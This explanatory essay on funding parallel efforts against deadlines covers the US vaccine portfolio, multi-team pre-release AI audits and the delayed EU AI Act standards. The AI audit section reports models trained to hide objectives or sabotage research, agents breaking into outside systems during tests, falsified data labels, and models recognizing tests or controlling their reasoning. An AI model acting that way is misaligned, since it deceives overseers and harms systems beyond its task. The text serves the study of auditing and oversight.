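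Ahuja and colleagues recommended that governments pay most of the cost of factories directly, whether or not the vaccine worked, rather than offer a higher price for successful vaccines. A price high enough to attract the less promising candidates would be more than the others needed. For example, suppose two groups each cost 10, and one has a 0.9 probability of delivering on time while the other has 0.3. A funder that pays only for results must offer 33 per delivery to attract the weaker group, so it will pay 40 on average for work that costs 20. The economists still wanted companies to bear part of the cost, so that those with no realistic chance would stay away.

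A single funder can also influence which approaches the groups take. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) points out that the possible approaches to a scientific problem are often public knowledge. Rivals who know the same options may all choose the same one, and then they could all fail for the same reason. A funder can pay some of them to try a different approach.

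### Six candidates on three platforms

The American program, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, officials looked for candidates with strong animal or early human data. The candidates also had to be able to start large trials between July and November 2020, and their makers had to be able to produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

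The officials chose six candidates, two on each of three platforms, so that a problem with one platform would not stop the whole program. A platform is a technology that can be adapted to make vaccines against different diseases. The mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making the coronavirus's spike protein, which trains the immune system to recognize the virus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself. Only the protein platform had already been used in licensed vaccines.

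The table shows each candidate's platform and its status on March 27, 2021, as given in GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The dates are when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized emergency use.

| Company | Platform | FDA authorization | Available by January 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | December 11, 2020 | Yes |
| Moderna | mRNA | December 18, 2020 | Yes |
| Janssen | Viral vector | February 27, 2021 | No |
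| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | None by March 27; initial results from its large trials announced | No |
| Novavax | Protein | None by March 27; results from its large UK trial announced | No |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | None by March 27; large trial not yet started | No |

Two of the six candidates would each have met the January date for first doses without the others. All six together missed the production goal. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, about a fifth of the 300 million goal.

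Both vaccines that were ready by January used mRNA, so the choice of platforms mattered more than the number of candidates. Picking two of the six candidates at random from the same platform would have given the government a one in three chance of a vaccine by January. Picking two from different platforms would have raised the chance to two in three, and picking one from each of the three platforms would have guaranteed a vaccine by then. These figures rely on hindsight about a single program.

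The government also saved time by overlapping trials and manufacturing. A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production. If the remaining trials and the factory work each take six months, doing them at the same time takes six months instead of a year. The risk is that some factories may produce a vaccine that nobody can use. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started manufacturing on a commercial scale, although the FDA had authorized only two of the vaccines. According to GAO's two reports, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines by the end of 2020, and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

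Government money for early manufacturing doesn't explain everything that went well. Ahuja and colleagues note that the government only agreed to buy doses from Pfizer, which expanded production at its own risk. At least one vaccine might therefore have met the January date even if the government had paid for no factories. But a government that relied on this would have had no backup if Pfizer's vaccine had failed, and fewer doses even if it succeeded.

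The vaccine candidates used different platforms but still shared some possible causes of failure. Janssen and AstraZeneca relied on the same company, Emergent BioSolutions, to make the active ingredient for the US market, and Novavax and Sanofi also shared a manufacturer. Global demand for materials affected all kinds of vaccines. Staff at one plant told GAO they waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had normally shipped within a week. The government therefore helped companies get scarce supplies.

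### The portfolio model

Six candidates were far fewer than Ahuja and colleagues thought the United States should support. In their model, as it stood in August 2020, a candidate succeeds only if it clears four hurdles:

- A Covid-19 vaccine has to be feasible at all (90%).
- The platform has to work (80% for established platforms, 60% for mRNA and 40% for DNA).
- The particular version of the platform, which the model calls a subcategory, has to work (80%).
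- The candidate itself has to succeed (from 14% before human trials to 50% in phase 3, the last and largest trials before approval).

Success includes both passing the trials and quickly reaching large-scale production. A candidate's overall chance of success is the product of the four numbers. For an mRNA vaccine in phase 3, this is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22%, compared with about 29% for a viral-vector vaccine at the same stage. A government that backed only the platform with the best odds would therefore have passed over mRNA, the platform that met the January date.

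Candidates can share the first three hurdles, so the model has three layers of shared causes, compared with one in the earlier example. Two phase 3 viral-vector vaccines from the same subcategory have a 43.2% chance of producing at least one success. Replacing one of them with an mRNA vaccine raises this to 43.5%, even though the mRNA vaccine is less likely to succeed on its own.

The effect is larger with six candidates. If all six are in phase 3, with two from the same subcategory on each of Operation Warp Speed's platforms, the chance of at least one success is 74%. Treating the six as independent would give 84%. If all six were viral-vector vaccines from one subcategory, the chance would be only 57%. No portfolio's chance of success can exceed 90%, because all Covid-19 vaccines share the first hurdle.

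These probabilities combine historical data with expert judgment, and other experts might have chosen different ones. For example, the model includes viral vectors among the platforms with extensive past use, but according to GAO, no licensed vaccine had used the type of viral vector in Operation Warp Speed.

With capacity priced at $10 per course per year, the best portfolio for the United States contained 27 candidates. It could produce 462 million courses a month, more than the country's population, because Ahuja and colleagues expected only 98 million of them to come from successful vaccines. The portfolio cost $170 per person and brought an expected benefit of $923. Chile, where the benefits per person were much smaller, should have supported 12 candidates. This fits Scherer's finding that larger benefits justify more parallel projects.

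The first candidates brought most of the benefit. With half the budget, or $85 per person, the United States would have supported 18 candidates and gained benefits of $775 per person. The other $85 added $148. The extra spending was still worthwhile, but a funder with better uses for its money could reasonably have stopped earlier.

When Ahuja and colleagues assumed that candidates in the same subcategory were more likely to fail together, the best US portfolio grew from 27 candidates to 30. In the earlier model, the shared cause instead reduced the number of groups worth funding. The results differ because a vaccine buyer can respond to a shared risk by adding candidates that use other technologies, while the groups in the earlier model were all exposed to the same cause. But the test also changed the candidates' own chances of success, and the share of capacity expected to succeed rose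 from 21% to 27%, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the stronger link between failures.

In early 2021, the economists estimated that the United States would finish vaccinating its population in July, compared with March if it had had the capacity they recommended and October without any early investment. They valued the benefits of the government's actual early investment at $390 billion and those of the recommended investment at $557 billion. The government therefore achieved 70% of the estimated benefit with far fewer vaccine candidates than the model recommended.

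Several vaccines had succeeded by then, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledged that diversification had not been critical so far. They couldn't tell whether the world had been lucky or their probability estimates had been too low. But diversification did matter for the January date, because only one of the three platforms was ready.

### How far the comparison holds

The figure of 27 was so high mainly because vaccine capacity was cheap compared with the harm it could prevent, so a funder of AI safety work shouldn't take it as the number of groups it needs. In the simple model, two groups are worth funding when p is 0.6 and each costs a tenth of V. If p falls to 0.2, the number of groups rises to four, and if the cost of each also falls to a hundredth of V, the number rises to 14. Most research funders can't assume their costs are that small compared with the benefits, and they have much less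 money than the US government had in 2020.

Extra vaccines were also useful when the first ones succeeded. Moderna's doses added to the supply from Pfizer, whereas a second report with the same findings may add little to the first. Having several vaccines also helped when a problem appeared after authorization. On April 13, 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the use of Janssen's vaccine while they reviewed six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot. Vaccination could continue because the country had two others. A second report could help if someone found a serious error in the first after publication, but only if the second didn't contain the same error.

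Vaccine trials also gave the government a clear way to compare candidates. They measured how many people fell ill with and without the vaccine, and the first two vaccines were each about 95% effective. A funder that reads two half-finished policy reports has no such measure. If it can't tell which is better, paying for both drafts and then dropping one achieves much less. In Nelson's example, a second prototype would cost another $10 million and save no time if testing provided no information about the designs.

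Because there was one large buyer, it could choose candidates that were unlikely to fail together. AI safety groups often have separate funders, and each may support the approach that looks best to it. These funders could get some of the same advantage by telling each other what they plan to fund before work starts.

The biggest difference is that a vaccine arriving a month after the target date lost that month's benefits but kept most of the rest. Parallel development was therefore worth paying for mainly because each month was so valuable, as in the earlier case of work without a deadline. In January 2021, Covid-19 was killing about 300,000 people a month and reducing the world's output by about $500 billion a month. Janssen's vaccine missed the January date by four weeks and could still protect people in March, whereas a briefing that reaches legislators four weeks after a vote cannot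 change the result.

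## Testing one AI model with several teams

Before a company releases an AI model, several teams may test it for dangerous behavior. The release date is their deadline, because later findings can't affect the decision to release. Often only one team needs to find a serious flaw, and the earlier probability model then applies, with p as the chance that a team finds the flaw before the release. Unlike the vaccine developers, who worked on different products, these teams all examine the same one. Whether they fail together depends on what the company lets them see and how they search.

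### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes how one team deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams, who knew nothing about the training, then tried to work out what the objective was.

Developers use reward models during training to score a chatbot's answers roughly as a human judge would. These scores can contain systematic errors. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 such errors, including one that gave high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned to seek high scores in general. The researchers then trained it not to admit that it was doing so.

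All four teams received the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. The teams began by investigating freely. Anthropic then told each team about one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and which other behaviors had the same cause. To succeed, a team had to say that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and identify all 52 behaviors.

The teams catalogued the model's odd habits, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy) and tried to get it to reveal what it was withholding. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents that had taught the model about the errors in 90 minutes.

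If the missing data caused the failure, three more teams with the same restriction would probably have failed too. One team with the data would have been worth more than all of them. A funder who counted teams would have missed this, because the fourth team may have been just as skilled as the others.

The score alone is weak evidence for this explanation. If access made no difference and one team failed through bad luck, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. How the other three teams succeeded is stronger evidence. They all found the small set of documents about reward-model errors, which the fourth team had no way to find, and could then read the full list or ask the model for everything on the subject.

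This also makes the three successes less reassuring. When a model picks up a bad objective by accident, its training data may contain no documents that explain the problem. Without such documents, all three teams might have failed. Anthropic makes the same point about the documents and advises against drawing strong conclusions from an experiment with only four teams. The experiment also used only one model, and the same company built the model and designed the test.

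Different methods can also depend on the same clue. The best-performing team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder, and Anthropic's researchers at first thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was concealing. Then they tried an ordinary search of the training data, which ranked documents by how close their meaning was to the same prompt, and it worked equally well. For that task, a second team using the search tool would have almost duplicated the first team's work.

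The two methods did differ on another task. When the researchers started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate, the search found only more recipes. With the sparse autoencoder, they found that the model's internal activity also involved reward-model errors. By switching that activity on and off, they confirmed that it caused the model to add the chocolate. A funder choosing a second team should therefore ask which flaws that team's method could find that the first team's could not.

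### Many copies of one automated auditor

People can take this kind of test only once, because afterward they know the answer, but AI agents can start again from the same point as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which they gave the same challenge to an automated investigator. A single run solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and the agent often got stuck on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

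The copies add little calendar time because they work simultaneously. In reading-group notes on the work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Boyer (2025) writes that a run takes three to eight hours and that the pooling agent starts from ten reports. If ten runs each have a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one finds the answer is 75%. Pooling succeeded only 42% of the time, about what four runs would achieve if someone could always recognize a correct report.

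A likely cause of this gap is that the pooling agent can't tell which report is right. Out of ten reports, it can expect one or two to be correct. Shared failures probably don't explain the gap, because the copies start from the same point, face the same model and differ only by chance, so their successes should be independent.

At least one of the ten reports had the correct answer 75% of the time, but the pooling agent submitted it only 42% of the time, or in a little over half of those cases. If that fraction stayed the same, doubling the number of runs to 20 would raise the success rate to only about 52%. Recognizing every correct report among the original ten would raise it to 75%. A company with a week left before a release might therefore gain more by checking the reports better than by ordering more of them.

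Running extra copies of an auditing agent protects against one run following a bad lead, but not against a flaw that the agent can't detect at all. The researchers' second agent, which builds tests for a behavior that a person has described, succeeded in 88% of runs. Its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors, so a second run would often fail where the first had. Two runs would therefore both fail more often than the 1.4% expected if failures were independent.

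A third agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of the 10 behaviors that the researchers had implanted. A commenter on the post pointed out that all three agents had missed two of the more dangerous ones: deliberately doing poor research, and writing code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. More copies of any of these agents would be poor insurance against such flaws.

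The automated runs provide better evidence about access than four human teams could. The researchers found that tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to solving the original challenge. But they had used that challenge while developing the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, which makes them imperfect substitutes for human teams.

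How often a technique succeeds depends heavily on the model being tested. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later gave a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, much the same hidden objective as the original test model. Two questioning techniques had exposed the original model's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but both almost always failed on the new model after it was trained to conceal its objective. At a success rate of 11.4%, 20 attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success, but at a rate near zero, even hundreds of attempts may find nothing.

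Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible clue inside the new model. One piece of its internal activity appeared both when it exploited the reward-model errors and when it processed the documents about them. They didn't run a new contest between teams, so they don't know whether this clue would have led anyone to the answer. But it suggests that, after questioning has failed, the next team would do better to look inside the model than to question it further.

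Researchers need many test models to find out which auditors fail on the same ones. In 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors. A funder could use such a collection to check whether two auditors miss the behaviors in the same models, which their separate success rates wouldn't show.

### Finding the evidence among thousands of tests

In another blind test, the automated auditor found the evidence but left most of it out of its conclusions. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to evade the audit. They added two harmless models and asked an auditor to identify the saboteurs.

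The automated part of the audit used about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, one of the paper's authors, then had two hours to classify the five models using the results. He has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits before a release. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

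The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the overall summary left it out for two of the models. The average scores didn't reveal those two either, because all five models behaved oddly in many other ways. Bowman caught them by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behavior.

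As with the pooled investigator, much of the loss came after the tests had run. Another thousand transcripts might have added evidence, but the same summary could have left that out too. A second person reading the worst transcripts would probably have been better insurance, at least if the first reader had been short of time. Two hours was enough here, but these saboteurs weren't trying to hide.

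The comparison was harder than usual because the harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own against a normal Claude model. The test was easy in other respects. A model would be much harder to catch if it did slightly bad work and made it look like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognized a test. Every copy of the auditor might miss the problem in either kind of model.

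Each additional auditor also adds a chance of a false alarm, which the simple model leaves out. Bowman saw some warning signs in the harmless models that he would have followed up in a real audit. If two independent auditors each wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them flags it is 19%. A company that delays a release whenever any auditor raises an alarm will delay more safe models as it adds auditors, unless it has time to check what they found.

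### Overlapping tests of GPT-6 Astra

In a real release, nobody knows beforehand which flaws the model has, and different evaluators may find different ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports results from the company's own tests and from outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage.

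Their work overlapped on the risks that Astra would attack systems outside its assignment during a difficult hacking exercise and that it would sabotage research.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks on two planted services outside the assignment | No attacks |
| UK AISI | Attacks on outside targets in simulated exercises | 60 of 499 runs; 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet |
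| UK AISI | Sabotage of simulated AI safety research | None found |
| Apollo Research | Falsified data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the first risk had become urgent in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then designed a test around the kind of very hard exercise that was central to the incident. It planted vulnerable services near the assigned target and watched whether the model would attack them as a shortcut. Astra never mounted a substantial attack, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

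UK AISI tempted Astra in a different way, using simulations in which earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 12% of runs, Astra took malicious actions such as trying to slip harmful code into an outside software project. On September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra took such actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, Astra had done much better than its predecessor.

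A second run of OpenAI's test would probably have produced another result of zero. UK AISI found the problem because it tested a different situation. OpenAI warns that its result covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises and doesn't prove that Astra will stay within every limit elsewhere.

UK AISI's result also has a weakness, because other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered, and Astra often considered that the situation might not be real. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems. UK AISI was still investigating this when the system card came out. It noted that models from another developer had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignment.

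UK AISI saw no research sabotage in its simulated AI company, but Apollo did find some in its own research task. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of Apollo's runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes repeated the false claims when Apollo asked about them afterward. A test of 500 runs would have a 43% chance of missing behavior that occurs at this rate, so repeating tests can be valuable when a flaw is rare. But the two evaluators used different tasks, and nobody knows whether the same rate would apply in both.

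OpenAI and UK AISI each concluded that Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. The second team's confirmation matters if a company might otherwise dismiss the first result as a fault in the test. Gray Swan tested a separate risk, whether attackers could redirect Astra with instructions hidden in outside content, so its work was not a backup for the sabotage tests.

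### What an evaluator can finish before a release

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. Outside evaluators' access before a release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo delivered its results on time, but said the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about the model either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

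UK AISI also ran short of time. It couldn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in that model's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A change shortly before release can make all completed tests out of date, however many teams ran them.

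Test results can affect the decision to release a model only if they arrive before the release. UK AISI's main findings about Astra arrived in time, since OpenAI included them in the system card, and OpenAI released the model anyway with additional monitoring. UK AISI published its own post 25 days later. That was too late to affect the original decision, but the post could still inform customers, other developers and any later restrictions on the model. Late test results therefore keep more of their value than a briefing that arrives after a vote, as long as the company can still change or withdraw the model.

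Even with more time, evaluators would still share some causes of failure. Apollo found that 50.6% of samples from Astra at its highest reasoning setting included a statement that it was being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, several evaluators whose tests look artificial may all miss the same flaw.

Shared tools could have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source auditor that uses AI agents to test other models. Anthropic's sabotage audit and UK AISI's simulations of hacking exercises both used a version of it. Free tools help small teams finish on time, but if a model learns to recognize Petri's scenarios, every team that relies on them could have the same problem. OpenAI's planted services were a useful complement partly because they tested Astra in a different way.

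### Access and embedded evaluators

The most basic shared cause is the company's control over access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Without access, UK AISI's expertise did not improve its chance of finding a flaw in the model before release. If a company refuses all outside testing, adding more outside evaluators does not improve that chance either.

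Companies have a reason to be careful about access, because every new evaluator adds another place where something can go wrong. On August 4, two testing organizations reported that models had tried, sometimes successfully, to break into outside systems during tests in July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of the organizations, UK AISI, had recorded 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says two of the 19 involved its model.

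Anthropic had similar trouble with an outside partner. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had reached other organizations' live systems. According to The Next Web, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet. This is an example of the first of Sagan's three problems with extra guards, in which added protection creates a new way to fail. The rate was about one incident in 47,000 runs, but automated testing can reach that many runs quickly.

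In September 2026, AI companies pledged to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories. This could ease the two main constraints in the cases above, time and access. Embedded evaluators could start months earlier, instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before release. They could also examine training data or internal activity that a company might not want to send outside. The team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 experiment lacked this kind of access.

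Embedding one evaluator may therefore do more than adding another with restricted access, just as strengthening one research group may do more than funding a second. But over time, an embedded evaluator may come to use the same tools as the company's staff, talk to the same engineers and accept the same assumptions about where problems are likely. It will then tend to miss what the staff miss. It also depends on the company for continued access. A pledge helps most if the evaluator can choose its own tests and publish results that the company dislikes, and if the company can't end the arrangement just before a difficult release.

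A company could combine the two approaches by embedding one evaluator and giving another a copy of the model without telling it what the first had found. The second evaluator would have less access but would be less likely to inherit the first one's assumptions. The two could compare results a week before the release, in time to investigate any disagreement. OpenAI and UK AISI ranked Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders, and users learned of this only after the release.

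## European AI standards: one supplier that missed the date

A company can give the same AI model to several evaluators, but the European Union relied on a single committee for the technical standards behind its AI Act. The committee published its first standard 15 months after the original due date. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and puts some of its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Most of these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026.

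The Act describes the duties in deliberately abstract terms. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but the law doesn't specify which tests or documents are enough. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that the EU leaves this detail to voluntary standards drafted by industry experts.

Companies have a strong reason to follow these standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a system complies with a harmonized standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. This benefit, called the presumption of conformity, applies only after the Commission, the EU's executive, has requested the standard, reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Without a standard, a company must still obey the law, but it has to work out how to do so and then defend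 its approach.

### Why one committee got the job

EU law recognizes three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical technology) and ETSI (for telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Frost (2022) reported in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* that all three considered the planned work within their competence.

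By December 2022, the Commission had dropped ETSI from the list. Digital Policy Alert's *Drafted European Commission standardisation request regarding Artificial Intelligence* notes that the new draft addressed only CEN and CENELEC and gave ETSI a consulting role. The German industry association Bitkom objected in *Standardisation Request AI* that this would harm a major part of European industry.

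The Commission kept the arrangement in its later requests, and the 2025 version gives no reason for it. The joint committee did have practical advantages. It already existed, brought together experts from more than 20 countries, and could keep definitions consistent across ten related subjects.

But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which concerns the cybersecurity of digital products, is addressed to ETSI as well as CEN and CENELEC. A request to several bodies doesn't necessarily create duplicates, since they can divide the standards among themselves.

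### A due date that kept moving

The standards were due well before the duties began, which should have left time for the Commission to review them and for companies to adapt. The table shows how the due date changed.

| When the date was set | Document | Standards due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Draft request | January 31, 2025 |
| May 2023 | First request | April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Replacement request | August 31, 2025 (August 2026 according to JTC 21) |
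| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC's emergency measures | Last quarter of 2026 |

The sources differ on the third date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives August 31, 2025, ten weeks after the decision. A JTC 21 presentation from September 2025, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026. In the same presentation, the committee projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so it already expected to deliver most of its work after the duties began.

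The presentation gives three reasons for the slow progress. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many participants took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The timing of the law probably added to the delay. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, but the EU didn't publish the final Act until July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. The Commission later had to revise its request to match the Act.

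In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public consultation, the two bodies could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition.

The first standard came out in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have. Publication alone doesn't give it the presumption of conformity, and a June listing, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marked it "Not Harmonized". The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a consultation draft in May.

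The total number of JTC 21 publications overstates its progress on standards for the Act. A factsheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 publications, including EN 18286, and 35 more in development. But of the five published documents it names, three are technical reports and one covers the skills of AI ethicists. Only EN 18286 is identified in its title as written for the Act.

The faster process was also less open. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In a letter about the original complaint, the Ombudsman pointed out that the standards involve broader choices as well as technical ones. A small drafting group can work faster, but it gives other people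 less say in those choices.

### Two fallbacks

A duplicate is a second attempt at the same deliverable, while a fallback is a different and often weaker deliverable that can serve if the main one is late. Suppose the main deliverable is worth 100 and has a 0.6 chance of being on time. A fallback worth half as much, with a 0.9 chance of being ready, adds 0.4 × 0.9 × 50 = 18 in expected value. An equally good duplicate adds 24 if its delays are independent of the first group's, but only 15 if both groups share the cause of failure in the earlier example. In that case, a fallback that avoids the shared cause is better insurance, and it may also be cheaper.

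If standards are late, *Article 41* of the Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself. These give companies the same presumption of conformity as the standards would, and the Commission must repeal them once it lists a harmonized standard covering the same requirements.

The Commission hadn't used this power by July 2026. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers they weren't then considering it. The law that later postponed the duties cites the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" as one reason, so both the standards and their fallback were missing.

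Article 41 makes the fallback start late. When a standards body has accepted a request, the Commission can't use lateness as a reason to step in until the due date has passed. It must also expect that no suitable standard will be listed within a reasonable period, so a promise that standards would arrive soon could be a reason to keep waiting. Before preparing a draft, it has to tell a committee of national representatives that these conditions are met. Every extension of the due date therefore delayed the fallback too. The Commission would have had 15 months before the duties began if it counted from April 2025, 11 months from August 31, 2025, and none from August 2026.

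Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, gives reasons to use this power sparingly. It is unclear who would help draft the specifications and whether the process would be as open as ordinary standards work. Reusing international standards could also cause copyright disputes. An existing international standard might not fit the law either. According to the Commission's FAQ, ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, has different aims and definitions from the quality management system the Act requires.

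The Commission might also have been late with common specifications. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification* reports that it missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. One official said the guidelines needed more work to give companies legal certainty. Common specifications would have faced the same difficulty, so their risk of delay wouldn't have been fully independent of the risk to the standards.

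The other fallback, a voluntary code of practice, covered the Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and providers could follow the code until harmonized standards were available. Independent experts drafted the code with input from nearly 1,000 participants. It was due on May 2, 2025 and came out on July 10, ten weeks late but 23 days before the duties began.

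Those duties started on time because the due date had been set three months before the real deadline, which left room for the delay. The Commission couldn't impose fines for another year. The 2026 amendments left the duties in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The standards had a much larger margin, from April 2025 to August 2026, but their delay was even longer.

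The code was probably easier to finish because a few experts controlled the text and national standards bodies didn't have to approve it. Its legal effect is also weaker, since it gives no presumption of conformity, which made it less valuable to companies but left less to dispute. JTC 21 gained some of the same advantages from a small drafting group and the option to skip a vote, but only after the standards were already late.

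The code doesn't show that a similar document would have been ready for high-risk systems. Those systems range from hiring software to medical devices, so the same experts might have needed much longer. Still, a simple interim guide to the most common high-risk uses would have been a more realistic backup than a second full set of standards.

### The law moved the deadline

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin.

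| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Late standards were only part of the reason for the delay. The regulation also mentions late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to supervise the rules, so a complete set of standards might not have prevented the delay. There was political pressure too. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* refers to media reports that large technology companies had lobbied for looser rules.

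A second group is less valuable when the deadline can move, but it is still worth something. Suppose the harm from missing the date is 100 if the deadline stays in place and 30 if legislators postpone it, because people go without protection in the meantime. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average harm is 65. A second independent group with p = 0.6 then reduces the expected harm by 0.24 × 65, or about 16, compared with 24 if the deadline were certain to hold and about 7 if postponement were certain.

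Companies that counted on the delay were taking a risk, because the amending law appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before the original date. A group preparing a deliverable should consider the chance of an extension when estimating how much harm lateness would do, but still plan to finish by the published date.

### The cases for and against the delay

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the proposal, said it was "not about backing down from the rules" and argued that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the duties began. Without them, each company would have to interpret abstract requirements alone, and national authorities might interpret the same requirements differently. Kommerskollegium says that companies without harmonized standards often have to pay for expensive outside assessments. The lack of standards is hardest on small companies,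 which are less able to afford lawyers and assessors.

EU product law lets some manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonized standards. For high-risk AI, the AI Act keeps that option only if standards or common specifications cover all the technical requirements. Eight of the ten areas in the Commission's request cover those requirements. If the work in each area had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all eight would be ready only 43% of the time. An equally reliable backup for one area would raise this to 47%, while backups for all eight would raise it to 92%. EN 18286 doesn't help meet this condition because it covers quality management, which is not one of the eight areas.

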